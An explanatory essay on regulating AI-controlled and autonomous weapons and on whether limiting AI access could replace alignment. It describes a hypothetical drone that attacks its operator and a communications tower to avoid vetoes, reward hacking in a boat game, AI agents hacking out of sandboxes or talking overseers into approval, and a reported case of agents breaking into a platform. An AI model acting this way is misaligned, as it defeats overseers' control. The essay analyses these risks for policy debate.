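# Regulating AI control of weapons, and how it relates to AI alignment

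## What autonomous weapons, human control and AI alignment are

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, to recommend strikes and, in a smaller number of weapons, to attack without a person approving the individual strike. This raises the questions of whether weapons run by AI should have their own rules beyond the existing law of war, and whether such rules could replace AI alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. People who believe rules could replace alignment think, roughly, that an AI system with bad aims does little damage if nobody connects it to anything dangerous.

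The questions come from different communities, which can use the same phrase to mean different things. A lawyer in Geneva who worries about "loss of control" is usually thinking of a commander who cannot tell what a drone will hit, while a machine-learning researcher usually means an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The definition depends only on this function, so the weapon can be large or small, mobile or fixed, and even very simple.

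*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how these weapons select targets. The weapon works from a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, weight or sound, and a match with the profile triggers the strike. Because the user chooses a description rather than a specific target, they generally do not know which object will set off the strike, or exactly when and where. Much of the legal difficulty starts from this uncertainty, because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The ICRC holds that those judgements are for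 people to make.

An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI. A landmine fits the definition, and its target profile is a weight on a pressure plate. The ICRC also counts the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles, similar systems that protect tanks, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and then dive into a target. One of these, the Israeli Harpy, was finding and destroying radar transmitters in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Such a weapon needs no machine learning because it can detect the signal that a radar transmitter emits.

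Engineers can write a simple target profile as a rule and check it, but a machine learning system learns its profile from many examples, and nobody can read that profile from the finished software in the same way. The ICRC worries most about systems whose behaviour can change after activation. It concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them illegal under existing law.

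"Weapons run by AI" and "autonomous weapons" are overlapping categories. A mine is an autonomous weapon, but it isn't run by AI. Software that ranks targets for an officer to approve is military AI but not an autonomous weapon, so a law about autonomous weapons might not cover it.

Official definitions share a core meaning but differ in their details. The US definition, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012 and revised in 2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the text expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises. As Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, US policy does not require human approval of every attack, though officials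 often speak as if it does. The wording may soon change, since a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

States also discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on a working description. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair explained that the description covers systems based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers built them for. The chair also said that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a commander names a class of targets and the system determines which members of the class to attack, but not if the commander has personally identified a particular formation to attack.

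That line can be hard to apply. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the commander has still chosen the targets.

### The scale of human involvement

Human control is a person's real ability to understand, direct and stop a system's use of force. The usual shorthand describes a person's position relative to a "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A person *in the loop* must approve each attack. A person *on the loop* watches and can stop an attack. When people are *out of the loop*, nobody approves attacks or watches to stop them. The table places some common systems on this scale.

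| System | What a person does | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely flown drone | Chooses the target and fires | In the loop |
| Targeting recommender | Approves or rejects targets that software proposes | In the loop |
| Loitering munition with a chosen target (early Switchblade 600) | Chooses the target; software can steer the final dive | In the loop |
| Missile-defence gun in automatic mode | Watches, and can halt the firing | On the loop |
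| Loitering munition that finds its own target (Harpy) | Launches it, then nothing | Out of the loop |

Only the weapons in the last two rows are autonomous. The missile-defence gun is the standard example of a supervised one. Missiles arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot, so the crew decides when to switch the automatic mode on and off. Most autonomous weapons in service resemble this gun. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC is concerned that armed forces are using autonomous weapons against more kinds of targets and in more places.

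The targeting recommender is a decision-support system, which is software that recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. The ICRC treats these systems as a separate category of military AI with its own risks. The officer is formally in the loop, but may check none of the proposals properly if there are many to clear in a short time. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendations without enough checking, which is called automation bias. Terms like "in the loop" describe who acts last but not how much that person understands, which is why many states and campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control".

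Loitering munitions appear twice in the table because the type of hardware, and sometimes even the individual model, doesn't settle whether a weapon is autonomous. The American firm Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and Just Security describes it as able to carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. That practice makes the Altius semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but the drone looks like an autonomous weapon under the capability test that the UN expert group agreed on. The operator's role depends on procedure and settings, and an army under pressure could change both.

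Outsiders often cannot tell whether an army has used a weapon autonomously. In 2021 a UN panel reported that the Libyan government had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating forces without any data link between drone and operator. Some analysts called this a fully autonomous attack, which the manufacturer disputes. The Russian V2U drone may be a clearer case. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed it in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, though that account comes from the other side in the war.

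### Alignment, and how it differs from safety against accidents and misuse

Developers of modern AI systems choose a measure of success and train the system until it scores well, rather than writing out the behaviour they want line by line. They then check, imperfectly, whether the system has learned what they meant. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game, using the game's points as a stand-in for racing well. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same bonus targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without ever finishing the race.

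This is a small example of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. An "aim" here means any outcome that the system's behaviour reliably steers towards, and does not imply feelings or awareness.

An armed AI system could kill the wrong people because of misalignment, an accident or misuse. Distinguishing between these causes matters because they have different remedies.

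An accident happens when a system fails at the job everyone wanted it to do. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. The battery and its crew had the right purpose, but the classification was wrong, and having people in the loop did not prevent the accident. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of such failures.

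Misuse is a person using a working AI system to do harm. Suppose a militia gives a drone a target profile that matches any human being and launches it at a market, and every component works as designed. The UN human rights office warns that autonomous weapons aimed at people could spread to armed groups and criminal organisations, Anews reports. Alignment in the narrow sense of obedience to the user would not prevent the militia's attack, because an obedient weapon would carry it out.

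The best-known military example of misalignment is a thought experiment. In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, described a drone that was trained with rewards for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human operator could veto each strike. The drone lost points when the operator vetoed a strike, so it attacked the operator. When further training penalised attacking the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets reported this as a real simulation, but Hamilton then explained that the Air Force had never run it.

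The story isolates the mechanism of misalignment, though it is no evidence about existing weapons. The imagined drone identifies everything correctly and hits what it attacks, so better sensors would not help. The human veto doesn't help either, because training has made it an obstacle to a higher score. A system can behave this way only if it understands its situation well enough to find a way around the operator. A mine has no such understanding, and it would be odd to call one misaligned. The worry applies to more general AI systems, if armed forces put them in charge of weapons.

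In practice, accidents and misalignment overlap. Suppose a drone's software has learned from its training images that trucks under trees are military, and it attacks a farmer's truck in an orchard. One engineer would call this a recognition accident, while another would call it a small misalignment, because the software learned a different target from the one its developers intended.

### Where the two debates came from

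The argument over autonomous weapons grew out of robotics and humanitarian law. In 2007, the British roboticist Noel Sharkey began warning publicly about armed robots, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if such a machine committed an atrocity, there might be nobody who could fairly be blamed. Sharkey, Sparrow and others founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, and a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013.

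States took the matter up under the CCW that same year and held their first expert meeting in 2014. One of the treaty's protocols had banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had fully developed them, and the International Institute for Peace's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* says the treaty looked like a perfect fit for the issue, although few delegates knew the subject. States set up a formal expert group in 2016, and in November 2026 they extended its work by two years without opening negotiations on a binding treaty.

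Alignment research developed separately, with almost no influence from international humanitarian law. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure it is the purpose they really want. Only a few people pursued this idea until the 2000s, when a small group of researchers and philosophers took it up, mostly out of concern about future AI systems far more capable than people. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wide readership in 2014. The large AI companies now have alignment teams that work on the models those companies sell.

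Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked on both autonomous weapons and AI alignment. He signed the 2015 open letter in which AI researchers warned that autonomous weapons could "become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* counts more than 22,000 endorsers besides the researchers. Russell also went to the early CCW meetings to explain autonomy to diplomats. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction.

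Russell's case against autonomous weapons rests mainly on scale and draws little on that theory. If no weapon needs its own operator, a handful of people could launch an enormous number of them. *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell helped to make in 2017, shows swarms of tiny drones murdering students and politicians. The drones do exactly what their owners want, so in the terms above, the film is about misuse.

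The two literatures have since begun to overlap. In the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem*, a military-law reviewer treats a popular book on machine learning as a cautionary tale for advocates of autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a public falling-out over issues including whether the armed forces could use Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Claude is the kind of general-purpose system that alignment researchers study, and the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its use in war.

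## The argument for limiting what AI controls instead of aligning it

The hope that rules could replace alignment rests on three premises:

1. An AI system can cause a catastrophe only through means that people give it, such as weapons, money, computers or control of a power grid.
2. People can withhold the dangerous means, and will.
3. Withholding them is easier to do, and easier to check, than giving the system the right aims.

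Access limits are rules or designs that keep an AI system from operating weapons, infrastructure or other dangerous means. If the first two premises hold, these limits are enough by themselves to prevent the catastrophe. An AI system with bad aims would then be a faulty product that its owner could switch off. Good aims would also prevent the catastrophe, so the last premise is needed to explain why access limits are the better choice.

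The conclusion comes in a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, access limits replace alignment, and society can stop worrying about what AI systems aim at. In the weak version, alignment is still worth doing, but access limits deserve more of the money, talent and political attention than they now get. The strong version is true only if the limits have almost no exceptions, because a single army connecting the wrong system to the wrong weapon could be enough to prove it wrong. The weak version only requires that an additional researcher or hour of legislative time would do more good on access than on alignment. Several writers who seem to hold the strong version actually hold the weak one.

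### Who defends which premise

Jessica Dai, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, argues in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) that AI could cause human extinction only if people gave it the means. She objects that the claim "AI might kill everyone if it becomes too powerful" leaves out several other "ifs". People would also have to let algorithms make consequential decisions and give AI systems direct access to the power grid, utilities and computing. Every extinction scenario, she writes, involves a world "where we have decided to abdicate responsibility to an algorithm".

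She is much less confident that people will hold back. She thinks excited talk about AI's powers, including the warnings, makes people more willing to trust it with important decisions and so helps create the danger.

Dai also criticises alignment as companies practised it in 2023. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people or another AI system compared pairs of chatbot answers and picked the more helpful, harmless and honest one. A second model learned to predict those choices, and the developers then used it to improve the chatbot. Dai thinks this resembles a focus group for a product. In her view, it produces a chatbot that sounds good but leaves the capabilities that worried people roughly unchanged. She doesn't ask anyone to stop alignment research, though, and her criticism that current methods are shallow doesn't show that access limits would be easier.

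The journalist Timothy B. Lee comes closest to the strong version of this argument. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, he complains that safety advocates assume people will cede more and more power to AI agents, and then argue about how to make the agents benevolent. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as writing and running a program.) He would rather "just not cede that much power to AI agents in the first place".

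Lee was answering a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers wrote that checking an AI system's decisions is slow and expensive, so companies, governments and militaries may have to do less of it or lose to rivals that do. Lee had been tempted to check less himself while testing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which needed his permission to run potentially harmful commands. He often didn't understand what a command would do or why it was needed, and the requests became annoying, so he began giving blanket permission for many common commands. An officer who approves targets from a long list is in a similar position.

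Lee proposes limiting what an agent can access instead of relying on approval of each step. Claude Code could reach only the files in one folder, which made it fairly safe to let it edit them unwatched. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules go further and run each copy of the agent in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's real one. Security engineers call this principle least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access that the task needs. Lee thinks it suits AI better than staff, because an employee needs access for many different jobs in a week, while a company can make a fresh copy of an agent for each job and delete it afterwards.

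People then review the finished work before it takes effect. At a careful software company, automated tests run first, an experienced developer can reject the change, perhaps one percent of users receive it before everyone else does, and a stored history lets the company undo it. Lee expects this kind of review to survive competition, because carrying out a plan usually takes far longer than checking it. If an AI agent could design a factory in five minutes, the factory would still take months or years to build, so a month spent reviewing the blueprints would add little to the total time. He also thinks it matters only a little whether AI agents are capable of scheming, because organisations have long experience of limiting what a dishonest manager can do.

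This works well for factories but badly for a missile-defence gun, which leaves no time for review. Lee's examples of cautious organisations come from industries like finance, health care and aviation, where a serious mistake does more harm than a slow decision. His optimism also has exceptions. He thinks AI-designed viruses might justify tighter control of laboratories, and he sets aside the possibility of an AI system that rapidly becomes more powerful than humanity because he doesn't really believe in it.

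The most developed case for limiting what AI controls is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It describes the loss of control over AI in two steps. AI systems first gain power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings, as they become more capable. The powerful systems then escape human control. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, alignment researchers are pessimistic about keeping capable systems from gaining power, so they try to make powerful systems benign. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing without limit, but want to prevent those capabilities from giving AI systems more power.

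Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on a person approving every action, because they think that person ends up either approving actions without really checking them or losing out to a less careful competitor. Like Lee, they borrow least privilege from computer security. From safety engineering they take fail-safes, which return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop a system when some measurement passes a set limit. Stock markets gained new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor would also design systems so that people can reverse an AI system's actions.

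They expect restraint because organisations wait until a technology has proved reliable before trusting it. A robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might take the words literally, ignore traffic laws and steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They add that hospitals and regulators are already slow to adopt complex models where errors hurt people. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis had looked accurate in the developer's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases when hospitals tried it.

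*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, gives the sharpest reply. The group, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts that AI will soon speed up its own development. It argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis tools, doctors began typing cases into ChatGPT without any committee deciding to allow it. One study that the group cites found that 76% had used it for clinical decisions. The group also names the military as one of the three adopters that matter most, alongside government and the AI companies.

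Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay because, they explain, it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need a deeper analysis. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but that there was no equivalent race in nuclear power, because a country that neglects the safety of its reactors mostly hurts itself. They put civilian AI in the same class as the reactors. Armed AI seems to belong with the weapons, so anyone who cites their essay in favour of keeping AI away from weapons needs another reason to think that armies will cooperate.

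### Banning remote-controlled weapons as well

*If you are worried about dangerous AI*, an essay on the AI Horizon blog, applies the argument to weapons. It considers hypothetical AI agents that could do almost anything an average person can do with a computer, only better, and that would be very good at hacking. Such an agent could break into a drone whether the drone chose its own targets or took orders over a radio link. The essay therefore calls for a treaty that bans remote-controlled weapons as well as autonomous ones.

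The author gives the example of an AI system that tries to bomb the White House or the European Parliament, either because a criminal told it to or because the people inside are an obstacle to some other goal. A human pilot would probably refuse to bomb their own seat of government, however convincing the order sounded, but whoever takes over the controls of a remote-controlled drone doesn't need a pilot to agree.

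A ban of this kind would reach far beyond the weapons that states discuss in Geneva. A remotely flown drone has a person in the loop, so a law on autonomous weapons would leave it alone. The author admits that the world already has many such drones, and that both sides use them in the war in Ukraine. In case a treaty proves unrealistic, the essay suggests some lesser measures:

- Armed forces would keep strictly limited numbers of remote-controlled weapons and oversee their purchase more closely.
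- People would arm the weapons by hand, through a chain of command as close to unhackable as possible.
- The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it would be to operate from a distance, and nobody could ever operate nuclear weapons that way.

The author doesn't spell this out, but the proposal abandons the three-premise argument's idea that AI can act only through means that people give it. An AI system that can hack can, in effect, control anything connected to a network, so the useful limit is on what people connect to networks at all. That makes the policy more robust but restraint much harder to obtain, because armies would have to give up weapons that they value and that don't need AI. The author holds the weak version, calling alignment research a valuable endeavour but doubting how effective it will be.

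Narayanan and Kapoor also hold the weak version. "We are not against model alignment," they write in the 2025 essay, and they credit it with reducing harmful and biased outputs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favour a broad portfolio of defences "of which alignment is only one part". They say that resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, is the most neglected part and must become central. Their reason is that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to stay widely available, so no single developer's alignment work could protect everyone.

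### Whether withholding access is easier than alignment

Later sections test the first two premises by examining what an AI system could do without weapons and whether armies under pressure would hold back. The comparison with alignment could fail even if the other premises were true.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an argument that seems to support limiting what AI controls instead of aligning it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways around the refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will never change much, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker uses a deceptive email to get into a company's accounts. The attacker might use AI to search social media for personal details, choose promising employees to target, write each of them a persuasive message and then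 exploit the stolen passwords. None of these tasks is malicious by itself. Only the attacker's own software connects them, so the model that writes the email cannot distinguish a phishing attack from a marketing campaign.

Developers could give the model more context, such as the user's personal data, but this would violate the principle of least privilege and give attackers something new to steal. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to lie "downstream", where the harm would happen. Against phishing, these are email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training, all of which also work when a human wrote the message. Missing context would also be a problem in an army, where a model that summarises truck movements on a road cannot tell whether its users are planning a relief convoy or an ambush.

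This argument is convincing about misuse but applies much less to misalignment. The phishing model fails because a person hides their purpose from it. When a system is misaligned, it is the developers who don't know what they have built. Narayanan and Kapoor address this difference in one line, writing that the primary defence against misalignment "again, lies downstream", since a well-protected power grid would withstand a misaligned AI system just as it would a criminal. That may be true, but nothing in the phishing example shows that protecting the grid is easier than getting the system's aims right.

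Narayanan and Kapoor have other reasons for thinking misalignment is manageable, and the main one is that AI systems have to earn trust. A system that misreads its instructions would fail in low-stakes work and never reach a position where it could do serious harm. But this process could miss a system that behaves well during the trial and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and call it an engineering problem. They point out that developers can look inside their own systems and use other AI models to help detect lies. That may well work, but looking inside a model to find out whether it is deceiving people is alignment research. If organisations use the results to decide which systems get access to dangerous things, then access limits depend on alignment research for one of their main inputs.

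They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. The AI Futures Project reads this as advice to put such risks aside, and disputes the category. Nuclear war is supposed to be a risk that isn't speculative, but forecasters disagree about that too. On the prediction site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, while another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group also argues that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to treat it as safe. In early March 2020, for example, some commentators still thought that the worst predictions for the new coronavirus rested on too many unproven assumptions.

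How easy it is to limit an AI system's access also depends on who has to apply the limits. A few companies build the most capable models, but every organisation that an AI system might harm has to maintain its own downstream defences. Kapoor and Narayanan nearly concede this in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, writing that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and will be at real risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government has a poor record at all of these. They still prefer resilience to restricting who may have powerful models, because such restrictions depend on a single barrier and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. That short lag also weakens the case for relying on alignment, because a few careful companies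 cannot align the models that everyone else trains.

### Very capable systems and the question of loyalty

In the AI Futures Project's own scenario, a mediocre system of controls helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. The project also grants that such controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But it objects that they suit the early stages, when AI is close to human level, and would fail against a system far more capable than the people guarding it.

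To explain why, the group borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. A good password and some care with strange emails will probably stop not-Mossad, but nothing will stop Mossad. Ordinary computer security works because it can assume that the defender knows for certain who some friends and enemies are, that the enemy won't spend a state's resources on one victim, and that no hacker will ever overturn the legal system that makes hacking a crime. A hostile superintelligence, meaning an AI system far beyond human ability, would break all three assumptions.

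People who do face enemies like Mossad also use methods from espionage, where loyalty is a central concern. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. The group argues by analogy that it is better to avoid creating an AI system that wants to harm people, because no security measures will contain it.

This reply seriously weakens the strong version. A comment under Lee's article makes the same point in practical terms, saying that a sealed environment can hold an AI system only if the system can't hack its way out, and that human approval protects people only if the system can't talk them into approving. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* describes a real case of this kind of hacking. In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI,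 behaving in ways the company hadn't expected, together hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face.

However, the reply doesn't show that aligning AI is easier than limiting what it controls. A system clever enough to defeat every lock might also be clever enough to pass every test of loyalty, and even spy agencies sometimes trust disloyal officers. The analogy shows only that locks become less effective as the prisoner gets stronger. Alignment could get harder at the same time, in which case a sensible government would want both limits and alignment, and wouldn't rush to build the system.

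Much of the dispute therefore depends on how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in most real tasks AI will not do much better than people who work with AI. To test this view, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters especially because an AI system that could talk its overseers into anything would not need to break through its access limits. The AI Futures Project answers that both skills may well have a ceiling, but there is no reason to place it at the human level. Human forecasting itself improved greatly after the 1980s, as researchers identified exceptional forecasters and learned to combine their judgements. Access limits could provide most of the protection for a long time if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the ceiling,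 and would delay the danger if they are wrong.

The claim that access limits are easier to *check* is stronger, at least for the organisation that sets them. An engineer can read a list of permissions, or see that no cable runs between a computer and a launcher. Nobody can yet read a large model's aims from its internal numbers in the same way. But these checks cover only the access that people granted, not access the system might obtain for itself. The limits are also much harder for outsiders to check, since a rival state cannot inspect the software settings of a drone such as the Altius.

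### Treating the model as an insider

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took up the argument in an essay titled "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era" ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). According to NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026), Nadella wants companies to assume from the start that a model may be compromised. He argues that the company should decide what the model can access, and that the model should be unable to grant itself more access. An authorised person should be able to stop it mid-task. Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-resistant record that people can read, and no model should be the only check on its own work.

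Nadella argues that any capable actor with access to important systems, even one without malice, can make mistakes or be influenced by others, and that companies already plan for this with their staff. He says the controls have to sit outside the model because nobody can trace its behaviour back to particular training data. Having models watch one another is useful, but he warns that it can produce "nested black boxes", with one opaque system supervising another. Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags 'black box' AI risks* quotes his conclusion that the most trustworthy system will be the one that lets people "trust the model the least". The French technology site Clubic observes, in *l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite noire*, that Nadella leaves alignment aside and proposes an engineer's solution. It traces the central idea to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass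 or alter the mechanisms that govern its permissions.

Both Nadella and the AI Futures Project compare AI systems to people inside an organisation. Nadella uses the comparison to argue for relying on locks, logs and an emergency brake whatever the model's aims may be, while the AI Futures Project uses it to argue that those aims matter. Organisations with secrets vet their staff and also show each person only the files the job requires, and neither practice has made the other unnecessary.

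Governments may not be ready to do either with AI. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model inside a government agency can pose functionally the same risk as a human insider, but that existing programmes for detecting insiders have not adapted to it. The paper starts from an official American definition, in which an insider does harm, knowingly or not, by using *authorised* access.

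Access rules cannot fully protect an organisation from an insider, because the danger comes from access that the insider's job requires. A company can keep its programming agent away from the payroll, but a navy that wants software to defend a ship against missiles has to connect the software to the gun. The ship's safety then depends partly on what the software treats as a missile. The navy can still keep the software away from every other weapon on board, cap how long it runs and let the crew shut it off. Within those limits, the crew has to rely on the software doing what its developers intended.

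## Reasons for and against a law specific to weapons

International humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, including autonomous ones. Campaigners and most states want further rules specific to autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) describes the ICRC's proposal, which would ban weapons that behave unpredictably and weapons that directly target people, such as drones that hunt for people. It would allow the rest with restrictions, including guns that shoot down missiles.

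People favour such rules for very different reasons, only some of which would no longer apply if the weapons became good enough.

### Whether machines can follow the law of war

Distinction requires an attacker to tell a soldier from a civilian, and a soldier who is fighting from one who is surrendering or badly wounded. Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against expected military advantage. No sensor can measure military advantage, because it depends on the commander's plan. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, doubts that current machines understand context as people do. She calls the risk of misidentifying a target "incredibly high", according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

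The best-known reply comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who compares the machines with real soldiers instead of ideal ones. Soldiers take revenge, panic and shoot first when they are unsure. His *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) argues that a robot could do better. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire in doubtful cases. It feels no anger or fear, and could combine information from more sensors than a person can follow. It might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin cites the American warship Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as a likely example.

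Arkin is more cautious than this list suggests. His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he expected robots to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily". Recognising people who were out of the fight was still unsolved. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin sets the threshold for accepting these weapons at causing fewer civilian casualties than soldiers do. He opposed an outright ban as premature but supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards, so his argument favours a demanding rule.

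Most of the advantages that Arkin lists concern restraint, which helps only if the machine recognises what it is looking at. A robot that feels no fear will still shoot a farmer if it mistakes his shovel for a rifle. Machine vision has improved enormously since 2013, but an army still has to show that its weapon would perform better than its soldiers in the next war. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues explain why this is difficult in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). AI systems can be brittle, meaning their performance drops sharply in conditions unlike their training data, even when a person would think the difference irrelevant. A targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Even a weapon trained on many landscapes may do badly in the tropics if engineers tested it only in Europe and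 kept adjusting it to do well there.

People do not set a high standard for protecting civilians either. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited in Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Some of those drones were semi-autonomous, which normally means that a person chooses the target.

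### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and the bombing has a rationale, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners. A person who did the same would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who could be tried for the aircraft's actions.

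Sparrow argues that using weapons that choose their own targets would be unethical, because a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, and nobody could fairly be held answerable for the deaths they cause. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. In any case, they could neither predict nor control the choices of a machine that learns from experience, and nobody blames parents for everything their grown children do. The commander didn't control the choice either, if the machine really made it. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy, but such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war would still put a person at risk.

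This "responsibility gap" covers fewer weapons than people often assume. Sparrow accepts that commanders are responsible for weapons that are merely unpredictable, just as they are for an artillery shell that lands off target. A Harpy that dives into the wrong radar creates no gap. Sparrow's argument is about machines that make decisions in some stronger sense. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too young to blame.

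Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think that child soldiers show the opposite. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, like leaving a learner driver alone with the car keys. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes a similar point about Sparrow's commander, who chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. That would be fairer to junior officers, although volunteering to take the blame is not quite the same as being at fault.

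Simpson and Müller seem right about the moral question, but they admit that a smaller gap remains. They compare armed robots to bridges, which engineers build to a required degree of reliability that the paper calls a tolerance level. If a bridge meets that standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths. A robot might likewise meet a standard that tolerates attacks on, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, and nobody would be to blame for those attacks.

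They would allow this on two conditions. The enemy's civilians must face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and that risk must be as low as the technology permits. One objection is that the army using the robots gets most of the safety, while the other side's civilians bear the remaining risk. Simpson and Müller answer with an example. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. One policy nearly removes the risk for 19 million of them but makes it five times higher for the rest, at 1 in 100,000. It cuts expected deaths to 11, but only by sacrificing some people's safety for others'. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the other half, to 1 in a million. Ten deaths are then expected, and everyone is safer than before, though the risk is shared unequally. Simpson and Müller argue that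 armed robots are like the second policy, provided that the first condition holds.

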